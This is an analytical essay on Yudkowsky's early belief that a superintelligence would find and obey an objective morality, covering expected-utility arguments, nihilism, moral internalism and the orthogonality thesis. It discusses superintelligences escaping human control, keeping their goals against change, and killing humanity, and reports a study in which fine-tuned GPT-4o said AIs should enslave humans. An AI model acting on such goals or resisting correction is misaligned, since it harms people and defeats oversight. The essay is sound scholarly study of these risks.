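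This mistake removes his reason for counting a meaningless life as zero, though it doesn't make the subtraction wrong. A case cancels out only if all its outcomes are tied, and he still had to show that they are tied when life is meaningless.

The missing step 8 does more damage. Suppose that life has a meaning, but that a mind can understand it perfectly well without caring about it. The meaningful case then splits in two:

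| Case | Probability | Utility of building | Utility of not building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life has a meaning, and it moves every mind that grasps it | 0.45 | 100 | 0 |
| Life has a meaning, and a mind can grasp it without being moved | 0.05 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Life has no meaning | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of building is now 45 − 50 = −5, so it is better not to build. This is so even though, given that life has a meaning, there is a 90 per cent chance that the superintelligence will act on it. More generally, let m be that chance, G the gain if the superintelligence acts on the meaning of life, and L the loss if it does not. Then:

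EU(build) − EU(not build) = p × [m × G − (1 − m) × L]

The sign now depends on m, though still not on p. Building is worthwhile only if m is greater than L ÷ (G + L), or about 91 per cent in this example. If the loss were 100,000 instead of 1,000, m would have to exceed 99.9 per cent.

Someone who cares nothing for human survival should worry about this loss too. A superintelligence that understood the meaning of life and ignored it could also stop anyone else from ever acting on it, which would be about the worst possible outcome by the young Yudkowsky's own standard. His writings suggest that he thought this outcome unlikely but very bad. In *Singularity Analysis* he called it "very slightly plausible" that superintelligences would end up with essentially arbitrary goals. In the message of 24 February 1999, he described the result of a failure when an AI alters its goals as "unbounded catastrophe".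 If the loss has no bound, even a very slight chance of it can outweigh a finite gain.

In the same exchange, Bostrom suggested a better option than the two in the table, which was to give superintelligences respect for human rights as a fundamental value and let them revise it once they were intelligent enough to know what they were doing. If there is an objective morality that motivates every mind, they will discover it and replace the default. If there isn't, the default protects us. If the default reduces the loss in the second row from 1,000 to 200, the expected utility of building rises from −5 to 45 − 10 = 35. Yudkowsky replied that he would be happy with this "as a rational outcome of the debate", though he would still have preferred to leave initial goals out, for fear of driving the AI insane. That engineering worry doesn't rescue the original argument, in which the only choices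 were to build a superintelligence or not.

On 24 March, Dan Fabulich (1999) made a different objection to the calculation. He argued in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that "some goals have value" and "all goals have zero value" are not the only possibilities, because a goal may have value to one person and to nobody else. He imagined an AI breaking him down for spare parts. The AI might value this outcome positively and he might value it negatively, and if values are subjective, both would be correct. He would then be right not to support building such an AI.

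The possibility that values are real but subjective does not cancel out. Let s be its probability, and let p be the probability that life has an objective meaning. Suppose that building is 40 better than not building if life has an objective meaning, and 100 worse, by the values of the person deciding, if values are subjective. The difference is now p × 40 − s × 100. If p is 0.5 and s is 0.1, building is better by 10. If p is 0.1 and s is 0.5, it is worse by 46. The answer now depends on how likely it is that life has an objective meaning, which Yudkowsky had hoped to avoid estimating.

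Yudkowsky answered within hours that the old description of the Interim Goal System was out of date and that he had "decoupled" the system from objective morality. He said the AI only had to assume that one option in any choice was the most correct, and that Fabulich could read this as most correct "to the AI" if he liked. A month earlier, Yudkowsky had told the list that his design did not depend on whether morality was objective, subjective or "flat", since an AI could make choices without initial goals.

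This may explain how an AI without goals could choose anything, but Fabulich had asked why he should want one to exist. The new version is a worse answer to his question than the old one. He has at least some reason to accept the result if the AI does what is objectively right, but no reason if it does what is correct to the AI.

Damien Sullivan had raised a similar objection in 1996. Yudkowsky took the problem more seriously in 2000, when he began to think about a fallback morality.

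### Can a decision ignore nihilism?

Nihilism here means the view that nothing is good or bad and nobody has a reason to do anything. Philosophers have separately debated whether someone who gives this view some probability may ignore it when making decisions.

Part of the answer depends on keeping nihilism apart from Fabulich's position. Kahane (2017), in *If Nothing Matters*, retells a story by the British philosopher R. M. Hare, whose young Swiss guest had read Camus and despaired because nothing mattered. Hare persuaded him that when people say something matters, they express their concern about it. The guest was concerned about many things, so many things mattered. Kahane points out that this cure works only if Hare was right about what "matters" means. Nihilism follows from two separate claims:

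- Nothing matters objectively.
- For something to matter just is for it to matter objectively.

Hare accepts the first claim and rejects the second, as Fabulich in effect did. Yudkowsky treats anyone who accepts the first claim as a nihilist, so his argument depends on the second as well. Kahane thinks the second claim has serious defenders, so the young Yudkowsky was not foolish to believe it. But he could not assume it in an argument meant to hold whatever the truth about morality.

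Jacob Ross, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, has argued for something close to the idea that nihilism in the full sense cancels out. In *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, Ross (2006) holds that when we choose a theory to act on, we should reject any theory on which all our options are equally good, however probable it is. If a theory makes the differences between our options very small, we do have to weigh its probability against the probability and the stakes of its rivals. Ross and Yudkowsky both allow us to act as if nihilism were false without believing that it is false.

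MacAskill (2013), in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, objects that Ross relies on a principle that conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and can lead to circular preferences. In an invented example, a donor is choosing between a museum, a hospital and an animal shelter, and takes three moral theories equally seriously. The first ranks the museum above the hospital, the second ranks the hospital above the shelter, and the third ranks the shelter above the museum. None of the theories can compare the remaining option with the two it ranks. If the donor compares two options at a time and ignores any theory that cannot rank them, they will prefer the museum to the hospital, the hospital to the shelter, and the shelter to the museum. They could then pay a small fee for each switch and end up with the option they started with.

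Complete nihilism would not produce this circle by itself, because it ranks nothing. A defender of Ross could therefore apply the rule only to complete nihilism. They would then have to explain why we may ignore a theory that ranks nothing but not one that leaves a single pair of options unranked.

MacAskill's other objection applies more directly to Yudkowsky's calculation. Yudkowsky represented a meaningless life as one in which every outcome has the same utility. Perhaps outcomes in such a life have no utility at all. The difference is like that between a race in which all the runners finish together and a race that nobody has run. The expected utility of building is then

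p × B + (1 − p) × (no number)

and this sum has no value, even if p is 99.9999 per cent. Nothing cancels, because there is nothing to subtract. This is what MacAskill means by calling nihilism infectious. Kahane's definition fits this reading better than it fits a tie. If all evaluative claims are false, as he takes nihilism to imply, then so is the claim that two outcomes are equally good.

It would be odd to conclude that nobody who has entertained nihilism can make a rational decision, and MacAskill does not recommend paralysis. He presents the infection as a problem for the whole attempt to handle moral uncertainty by maximizing expected value. Most people will feel that a theory that doesn't rank our options shouldn't prevent us from choosing between them, and it seems likely that some version of Ross's conclusion is right. But Yudkowsky treated the cancellation as trivial algebra, when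 it needs a principle that philosophers still find hard to state. Ross has kept working on the subject, and his publication list at USC Dornsife includes a 2025 paper with Joe Horton and a 2026 handbook chapter, both on evaluative uncertainty.

Kahane supports a different part of Yudkowsky's reasoning. He agrees that the truth of nihilism would make no practical difference. It would give us no reason to despair, since nothing could be bad about it, and no reason to carry on as before. But he thinks believing in nihilism would make a very large difference. Someone who stops believing in witches also stops believing that their neighbour is one. In the same way, someone who really believed that nothing matters would stop believing that suffering matters, and Kahane expects most of their concerns would then fade. He concludes that we have a reason to avoid believing in nihilism, and compares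 this to Pascal's wager. If nihilism is true, we lose nothing that matters by not believing it, and if it is false, we could lose a great deal by believing it.

This argument has the same structure as Yudkowsky's calculation, but it does not answer Fabulich's objection. Even if believing in nihilism would make our concerns fade, most people do not believe in it and still care whether they live or die. Philosophers who discuss purely moral nihilism usually take such concerns for granted. In *Moral Nihilism*, Williams (2023) argues against Edward Elliott and Jessica Isserow, who think that learning that nothing is morally right or wrong would usually make ordinary people worse off. Both sides assume that people can still be better or worse off if moral nihilism is true, and a superintelligence that killed them would presumably leave them worse off.

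Steps 3 and 4 of the old argument have serious defenders, provided they concern nihilism in the strict sense. The idea behind step 5, that we should find out what matters before we commit ourselves, has defenders too, including MacAskill, who draws nearly the opposite practical conclusion from it. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), he imagines ten billion people spending 10,000 years on the question of what is valuable before they build any particular kind of civilization or settle the stars. If humanity could last for a billion years, that would be a thousandth of one per cent of its time. MacAskill imagines people doing the research themselves and taking as long as they need, whereas Yudkowsky thought that people were not clever enough to do it and had perhaps ten years.

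### Why he thought there was no time

The deadline came from Yudkowsky's fears about nanotechnology. In January 1999 he told the Extropians list that its first applications would be "entirely destructive". He expected researchers at the nanotechnology company Zyvex or at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promoted the technology, to release their results naively. Somebody would then reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of tiny machines that copy themselves out of whatever they touch until nothing else is left.

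Billy Brown replied that people at Foresight had put a lot of thought into preventing this. Yudkowsky conceded that they might be able to stop machines that malfunctioned, but thought that nothing could stop machines designed as weapons. He also doubted that deterrence would work as it had with nuclear weapons. Nanotechnological weapons would be more destructive, a country could develop them with less warning, and striking first would give a greater advantage. A nuclear power that felt threatened might attack before its rival's weapons were ready.

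Brown thought that even a nuclear war would only delay the Singularity, at worst by setting industry back to its pre-World War II level for a couple of decades. Yudkowsky answered that what mattered was whether humanity would have a better chance the second time. He guessed that it would not, since the resources for nanotechnology would recover faster than the Internet. He also asked everyone on the list, whatever they thought of the Singularity, not to start a nuclear war deliberately.

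His solution was to build AI before nanotechnology arrived, through an open-source project on the scale of Linux that he meant to oversee. At 19, he wrote that he would not ask for more time "because Zyvex won't wait". In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that the project should finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to have a good chance of beating nanotechnology. He admitted that both technologies might develop more slowly, but thought that nobody could count on finishing by 2005 or on being able to wait until 2020.

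An argument for haste has to compare the danger of waiting with what one could gain by it. Let b be the chance that a superintelligence built now turns out well, w the chance that one built after a delay does, and n the chance that nanotechnology kills everyone in the meantime. Waiting is better if

(1 − n) × w > b

If b is 0.5 and a few years of careful work would raise it to 0.8, again using invented numbers, then waiting is better unless n is above 37.5 per cent. Yudkowsky gave reasons to think n was high but no figure for it. He also thought waiting would gain very little. In the message of January 1999 he wrote that keeping an AI sane was mostly a matter of "not doing stupid things", and that others could probably manage it from his design document if a truck hit him. If w is no higher than b, any danger is enough to justify hurrying. His sense of emergency therefore came as much from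 his certainty about how a superintelligence would behave as from his fear of nanotechnology.

His 2008 argument against haste fits the same formula. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he writes that being short of time does not lower Nature's standard. If a superintelligence built on vague ideas is almost certain to go wrong, then b is close to zero, and waiting is better even when it is very dangerous.

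*The Plan to Singularity* shows how completely the younger Yudkowsky had left out this possibility. He defined success as the existence of at least one mind beyond the human level with enough power to prevent catastrophe and "take the next step into the future". He defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System. He added that billions of deaths would probably count as at least a partial failure, since most people wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible. By these definitions, a superintelligence that killed everyone and carried on alone would have been at worst a partial failure.

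## Whether a moral truth would move every mind that grasped it

Yudkowsky's 1996 promise of ethical Powers and his 1997 calculation both depended on the assumption that a superintelligence would act on the moral truth if it found it. In 1998 he gave reasons to expect that an AI would keep a justified goal through many redesigns, but hardly any to expect that a moral truth would become its goal. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* explains why he saw no need for them. He had thought of "should" as "a kind of purely abstract essence of compellingness", so any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it.

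The assumption must be true by that definition, because anything that left a mind unmoved would not be a "should". But a definition does not show that anything fits it, or that what fits it is what people call right. If mathematicians found a proof that made every mind that understood it devote itself to counting grains of sand, counting sand would be a "should" in the young Yudkowsky's sense, but few people would conclude that it was morally right.

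### Moral realism and motivational internalism

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Either can be true without the other. A realist who rejects internalism may compare morality with medicine. Smoking damages the lungs whatever smokers believe, and many smokers know this but don't want to stop. An opponent of realism may think that calling cruelty wrong is simply a way of disapproving of it. Internalism would then be true, since disapproval is a motive, but there would be no independent moral truth for a superintelligence to discover.

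Yudkowsky's early belief requires that there be an objectively true morality (realism), that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and that knowing it compels such an agent to act on it (internalism). The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls these conditions the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that all three hold, but does not rule it out.

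These conditions make the old calculation harder to satisfy. In the earlier example, building a superintelligence was worthwhile only if it was more than about 91 per cent likely to act on the meaning of life, given that there is one. That probability is the chance that it finds the answer multiplied by the chance that it then acts on it. If the two chances are equal, each has to be above 95 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the product is 81 per cent, so it is better not to build.

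The usual form of internalism is also too weak to support Yudkowsky's early belief, because it implies only that a moral judgement brings some motivation. Someone who thinks they ought to give their savings to charity may want to do so and still spend the money on a sofa. An AI with a slight inclination to spare us and a strong one to make paperclips will make paperclips. Yudkowsky needed a version in which a moral judgement outweighs every other motive.

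Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that people who infer from moral realism and internalism that a superintelligence would be moral misunderstand what internalism implies. Suppose, as internalists do, that nobody sincerely judges an act wrong unless the judgement motivates them not to do it. A ruthless AI would then make no sincere moral judgements. It could still work out, better than any philosopher, which acts are wrong and why, even if we wouldn't call this knowledge moral judgement, and use it to predict who will try to stop it.

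Even if the whole Tall Order is true, humanity may not benefit. Häggström recalls that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* considers the possibility that the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence that obeyed this morality would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so we would die. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion galaxies are used to maximize pleasure. But people could arrange this only if they could choose the AI's values, and they won't be able to make an exception for one galaxy if morality compels every mind that understands it.

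### A mind that the argument does not move

In June 2008, three months before the autobiographical essays, Yudkowsky attacked the idea that any argument could compel every mind. *No Universally Compelling Arguments* includes Eliezer1996 in a short list of people who hoped that an AI left free of human interference would become virtuous by itself. Yudkowsky considers this hope a better motive than wanting to announce a principle that no machine can disobey, but it rests on the same mistaken idea that an argument could compel every mind.

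Yudkowsky begins by considering only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, of which there are about 2 to the power of a trillion. Any claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. So for any argument, however convincing it seems to us, we should expect some possible mind to reject it.

Counting does not prove this. Every one of those minds would also fit on a 125-gigabyte disk, without a single exception, because that follows from how we selected them. If being open to moral truth followed in the same way from being a mind, it would not matter how many minds there are. Yudkowsky's real case is a construction:

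1. A mind is a physical system, so its agreeing to an argument is a physical event.
2. Let the event be a transistor putting out +3 volts at a certain moment.
3. Someone could build an almost identical mind with a trapdoor under that transistor. At the right moment a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts.
4. The second mind hears the same argument and does not agree.

This breaks no law of physics, since the builder put the grey man there. For a good enough argument to persuade the mind anyway, a little blue woman whom nobody built in would have to appear and strangle him. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds" that process them.

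Yudkowsky thinks people resist this because they picture a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that reads the program and decides whether to follow it. He replies, "The code is not given to the AI; the code is the AI." A programmer can make an AI review its own code and report errors, but the code also does the reviewing.

The same holds for learning from evidence. Someone draws four red balls and one white one from a barrel. A common rule estimates the chance that the next ball is red by adding one to the number of red balls and two to the total, which gives 5/7. Another observer, who obeys the laws of probability just as strictly, could say 2/7 if she was sure from the start that the barrel held six red and six white balls, since two of the seven left would be red. We can't tell who is right from the draws alone, because each observer needs some prior belief to interpret them. Yudkowsky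 adds that if we removed every assumption from a mind to find an unbiased reasoner underneath, we would be left with a rock. The AI without goals that he described to Bostrom in February 1999 was close to this kind of reasoner.

It is less clear how much this proves about morality. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* applies the same argument to other subjects, after someone had cited the original essay as a decisive refutation of moral realism. Some possible mind would also reject any given proof in arithmetic, but this does not make arithmetic any less true. The argument therefore counts against the claim that moral truth would move every mind, but not against moral realism itself.

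A defender of the old belief can narrow the claim that a moral truth would move every mind, applying it only to minds that work. A superintelligence must predict and plan extremely well, so it cannot reject much of logic or arithmetic. A mind could reject one valid argument with little harm, but if it rejected every step of reasoning it would achieve nothing. Some arguments may therefore compel every mind that works, and perhaps moral arguments are among them.

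The next question is whether ignoring morality makes a mind less capable. An engineer who gets her sums wrong builds bridges that fall down, whatever they are for, but seeing nothing wrong with building one for an invading army does not make her build it any worse. If the comparison is fair, a mind can reject every moral argument without losing anything we would call intelligence. Yudkowsky's construction does not establish this, and followers of Kant dispute it.

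### A search for morality needs a test

Eliezer1999, who was convinced that he knew nothing about morality, left the search for moral truth to a superintelligence. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, a 2008 essay on metaethics, Yudkowsky asks where the superintelligence would get a procedure for that search. If the programmers cannot write one, they might write a second procedure to find it, or a third to find the second. At every stage, the program needs some way to tell a good candidate from a bad one.

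Suppose there are a thousand possible moral systems, and one is correct. A program that picks at random has one chance in a thousand of finding it. Ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the field would leave about one system, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, but the program needs the answers. The programmers can supply them or, if they already know something about morality, tell the program what to treat as evidence. A faster computer can test more candidates, but it still needs a test to apply.

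Yudkowsky quotes a remark by Marcello Herreshoff that we never bother to run a program unless we know something important about its output but don't know the output. Someone who uses a computer to multiply two large numbers doesn't know the product, but does know that the output will be the product. Eliezer1999 had no such knowledge about the program he wanted to run.

Yudkowsky had thought that even a mind with no moral knowledge would see that it ought to think about morality. But thinking means running a particular computation, and the mind needs a reason to trust that computation more than a Ouija board. The Interim Goal System rested on the assumption that thinking about an unknown goal would help to achieve it. We know that thinking helps with ordinary goals because we can recognise when we have reached them.

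Dan Fabulich made nearly the same point in 1998, when he said that a superintelligence would judge its rules by standards it already had. The 2008 essay adds that people have such standards too, so Eliezer1999 was wrong to say that he knew nothing. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. A person who believes that beavers are white, weigh 300 pounds and live in deserts has no beliefs about beavers, true or false, because we have to get some things right about a subject before we can be wrong about the rest. If a stone tablet read "Thou shalt murder", and no human being could ever see any reason to obey it, it is hard to say what would make the tablet a morality.

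A realist can accept most of this. Physicists began with a rough idea of what counts as evidence and ended with theories that nobody had expected. An AI might likewise begin with a few human judgements about cruelty and fairness and reach a morality that surprises us. But its makers would have to choose those judgements, and Yudkowsky had told programmers in 1998 to put in no values of their own. A realist might also say that intelligent minds perceive moral truths directly. The makers would then have to build an AI with this ability and would need some way to tell it from one that is confidently wrong.

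In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky explains what he thinks "right" means by comparing two calculators. Given 2 + 3, one calculates the sum, while the other calculates what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct. He thinks people are like the first. When they ask what is right, they are asking a long, complicated question about saving lives, having fun and much else, though none of them could write it all down. An AI told to "do what I want" would be like the second. If its programmer weakly wanted something rare, it could make him strongly want iron atoms and then supply plenty of them.

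The philosopher Toby Ord, whose summary had prompted the essay, asked in the comments where each person's question comes from, and said that philosophers usually call such a view anti-realism. The label matters little for predicting what an AI would do. On Yudkowsky's view, the question has a correct answer that does not depend on what anyone decides, but a superintelligence could know that answer perfectly and still not act on it, because it would be asking a different question.

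### The "hard problem of morality"

In the 1990s Yudkowsky had explained the difficulty of morality quite differently, as a "hard problem" linked to consciousness through pleasure.

Pleasure and pain are a natural place to look for a fact that moves whoever grasps it, because pain moves the person who feels it. Someone with a hand on a hot stove needs no further reason to let go. Internalism would be easy to believe if all morality were like that, but a torturer may know exactly how much his victim suffers and enjoy it. An argument for internalism from pain therefore has to include a reason why a mind should care about pain it does not feel.

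The theory also fitted badly with his plan to write an AI that would run on ordinary computers. He thought that consciousness needed new physics because no computable process could produce it. He suspected quantum mechanics was involved, and even considered closed timelike curves, which are paths through space and time that return to their own past. If morality depends on felt pleasure, and no ordinary computer can feel any, then his AI would lack the feeling it needed to understand. It might discover the new physics and build itself better hardware, but until then it would have to want to do so without being able to grasp the truth that was supposed to motivate it.

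In 2008 Yudkowsky rejects the way he arrived at the theory rather than answering it point by point. He had treated his own confusion as a feature of morality, then reasoned about how that feature might relate to other things that confused him. "Confusion exists in the mind, not in the reality," he writes. The fact that two subjects both baffle us is poor evidence that they are connected. He now thinks that one cannot plan around a gap in one's understanding, because the gap may hide anything, and his hid the question of whether the AI would care.

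### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) introduced the orthogonality thesis, the opposite of Yudkowsky's early belief. The thesis is that intelligence and final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, can vary independently. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever.

He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent one that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. "Intelligence" here means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals.

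The orthogonality thesis is easiest to defend with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom thinks the thesis can hold even if Hume is wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves. An extremely intelligent agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, might never acquire them, or might be so unlike us that it has nothing we could call beliefs and desires. Bostrom thinks the thesis could also be true if there are objective moral facts that move anyone who fully comprehends them, since full comprehension may require some faculty besides skill at planning.

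Bostrom illustrates this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether he is right, because the man could still be extremely good at planning his week around his preference.

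The thesis is thus compatible with moral realism, but partly because Bostrom defines intelligence in terms of skills such as planning. If "intelligence" included the ability to grasp moral facts fully, and such facts moved everyone who grasped them, the thesis would be false. The claim still has substance under Bostrom's definition, because skill at planning makes an AI powerful and is therefore the kind of intelligence that matters most to anyone whose interests might conflict with the AI's goals.

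Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the argument of people who warn about AI is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. When they say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean a mind that surpasses us in practically everything, which ought to include thinking about ethics. When they say that any intelligence can have any goal, they mean only skill at reaching a given goal.

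Müller and Cannon then ask whether one meaning could serve for both claims. They imagine a much improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Those who fear such a program suppose it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. To work this out, it would have to consider its whole situation and not just the board. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind that can do this would not also ask whether winning at Go matters. Humans sometimes examine their goals, change them and act on the new ones.

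Häggström replies that the AI could certainly ask, but it would use its current goal to decide. An AI that makes paperclips and wonders whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which goal leads to more paperclips, so it would usually keep the one it has, like the joy-maximizing AI in the earlier example. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and lists it among the aims that almost any goal gives an agent reason to adopt. Dung defends the orthogonality thesis in the same way. He grants that a superintelligence may know what is moral and be able to reconsider its goals, but says that in most situations it has no reason to change them.

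There are exceptions, and Häggström imagines one in which a stronger AI wants to protect ecosystems and can read the paperclip maker's goals. The stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets unless the paperclip maker adopts its goal. It also offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the paperclip maker does so. The paperclip maker adopts the new goal because this will lead to more paperclips.

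This reply works as long as the AI judges everything by its current goal, and Häggström admits that he assumes this. If the Tall Order is true, an AI that came to understand morality would give up making paperclips for moral reasons, and his defence would be circular. Müller and Cannon have shown that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but not that this reflection would lead it to morality. They themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

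*The Superwisdom Thesis* goes further and treats the ability to tell better from worse as part of intelligence. In a sense this must be right, since every planner needs a way to rank plans. But a chess program also ranks its moves, often better than any human, and this has nothing to do with kindness. Someone who wants to show that a superintelligence would have good values still has to explain why it would rank outcomes by how good they are rather than by how many paperclips they contain.

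### Kant, and the case from learned goals

Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral, so people can criticise some goals as irrational and not just as unpleasant. Müller and Cannon cite a 2010 paper by the philosopher David Chalmers for the contrast between Kant and Hume. If Kant is right and rationality increases with intelligence, an intelligence explosion should make minds more moral as well as more intelligent.

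Both conditions are open to doubt. The rationality Kant had in mind may already include respect for other people, in which case an AI could be superb at planning without being very rational in that sense. A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) similarly argues that even if rational agents with conscious plans and values tend to want the same things, a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals without being that kind of agent. One can also imagine a consistent villain. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

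Petersen nevertheless thinks that a superintelligence might be ethical, and his argument doesn't depend on Kant or on an objective morality. It starts from Bostrom's admission that nobody can fully write a complicated goal into a program. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples or clips too small to hold paper would count. The AI therefore has to learn its goal, and Petersen thinks it would do so by making its beliefs and possible goals fit together as well as it can.

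An AI that wants its plans to succeed must also cooperate with its future selves. "Future self" is an odd category for software, which can copy, split and rewrite itself. Petersen infers that the AI would see no sharp line between its future self and any other successor that carries on its goals. He applies the same idea to the past. The AI is itself a successor of its designers, so what they wanted is relevant to what its goal is. Other people shaped the designers in turn, so the AI would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

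Petersen's argument is weakest where it moves from an AI's successors to its predecessors. An AI has a practical reason to care what its successors want, because they will decide whether its goals are achieved. Its predecessors have already acted, so this reason doesn't apply to them. People know that evolution shaped them to have children, and many use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood their own goals. Petersen could answer that evolution never wanted anything, whereas designers do. But an AI can know exactly what its designers wanted without wanting it too.

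Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and he recommends great care. His argument has about six steps. If they were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 82 per cent to produce that figure, so a reader can find every step quite plausible and still doubt the conclusion. He excepts goals simple enough to write down exactly, such as making paperclips of a given alloy and shape. He says we would still be in serious trouble if such a goal can drive a superintelligence.

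Petersen's version would have suited the young Yudkowsky badly, because Petersen's AI becomes ethical by working from human goals, while Yudkowsky wanted an AI to find out whether human goals were worth anything.

### Could be immoral, or probably would be

These arguments concern what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the modest claim that a superintelligence could have immoral goals, then writing as if they had shown that it probably would. The criticism is fair, since a possible outcome can be very unlikely. A bridge player can be dealt thirteen spades, for example, but the odds against it are about 635 billion to one. Bostrom says that his thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. Counting the possible minds that have immoral goals wouldn't show how likely such a mind is either, because developers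 don't pick minds at random.

The modest claim, that a superintelligence could be immoral, is enough to defeat the old plan, because Yudkowsky's only reason to think his would not be immoral was the assumption that none could be. Judging how worried to be requires the stronger claim, and to assess that one has to look at how people actually build AI. Häggström, who defends orthogonality, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 per cent. Dung gives some tentative reasons to expect that orthogonality would hold for a superintelligence made by methods like today's, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the behaviour its trainers want.

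On the other side, intelligence may be linked to morality in practice even if nothing guarantees it. Dung reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg as an exception. One could add the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both committed Nazis. The evidence is hard to interpret. Many of the leading scientists in Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives and colleagues, so they did not need exceptional moral insight to oppose Hitler. They were also human, and humans start out with much the same feelings.

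### Evidence from language models

Language models are the first machines to give sensible answers to moral questions, so we can ask whether more capable models have better values. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe an unspoken assumption that better performance brings better morals. Two studies from 2025 give reasons to be cautious about this assumption.

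In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model eight selected questions about other subjects. It gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including the opinion that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a computer security class.

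A little extra training in a narrow skill thus changed how the model behaved on unrelated moral questions, and nobody made it less intelligent to achieve this. This poses a difficulty for the view that intelligence preserves good values. But it doesn't suggest that values vary quite freely either, since one kind of bad behaviour came with others.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have consistent preferences by asking many models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looking for a utility function that fit the choices. The more capable models were more consistent, in that they were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Their preferences also resembled one another more. Companies train their models on much the same text and in similar ways, which is a simpler explanation for this agreement than the young Yudkowsky's expectation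 that intelligent minds would agree. Similar training can also lead models to share mistakes. Some of what the models agreed on was unattractive, and GPT-4o's choices implied that a human life is worth more in some countries than in others.

Neither study shows what a superintelligence would do. Companies have since replaced the models the researchers tested, and even the newer ones learned about morality from enormous amounts of human writing and were then trained to behave acceptably. If such a model does what is right, it may be because people gave it those values, whereas the old belief was about a mind that nobody had given any values. Questionnaire answers are also weak evidence of what a system would do if it had great power and no one could correct it.

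## The first attempts to give an AI a morality

In 1998 Yudkowsky told programmers to keep their own values out of an AI, but two years later he was working out which values to put in. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, the change began with a small worry about a theory he still believed. He thought he had proved that building a superintelligence is right if anything is right, and he concluded that nobody could legitimately object to it. This mattered to him because he found the idea of people fighting over the Singularity unbearably stupid. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless.

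### The doubt of 2000

Yudkowsky's premises allowed an easy answer. If life is meaningless, then nothing is right, including respecting anyone's wish to live.

Yudkowsky kept thinking because people act on their wishes whether or not the wishes are justified. Someone who wanted to live even in a meaningless universe had a reason to oppose his project and support a rival one that promised to spare them. That conflict would start while life might still turn out to have a meaning, and it could delay the superintelligence that was supposed to find it. So by his own standards he had to take these people into account.

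One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute's work. Yudkowsky felt that people who help out of altruism should really be doing what they think they are doing, and Atkins presumably did not think he was paying for his own death. Yudkowsky could have kept quiet about it, but he tried to live so that he would not be embarrassed if his thoughts were broadcast to the whole world. He also thought honesty was practical, because people are poor liars and someone might invent a reliable lie detector within the next thirty years.

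Neither consideration implies that a person's wish to live matters in itself. A farmer who had never heard of the institute could not fund a rival project or feel betrayed by this one, so the reasoning gave Yudkowsky no motive to spare her. In 2008 he says that his reasons did not matter, only that he started to work on the problem. He was a perfectionist who saw a small hole in an otherwise perfect theory, and he did not yet know how hard it would be to fill. He later heard other people who hoped to build AI excuse themselves by saying that the problem was too hard or that there was no time.

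The patch Yudkowsky had in mind was a fallback morality for the AI to follow if it found no objective one. The programmers would have to write it, so for the first time he could not leave the details to a mind smarter than his. He already knew that no single moral principle would be enough. He also knew that labeling data "happiness" tells a computer nothing about happiness, since the program would run the same way if the label were "G0025".

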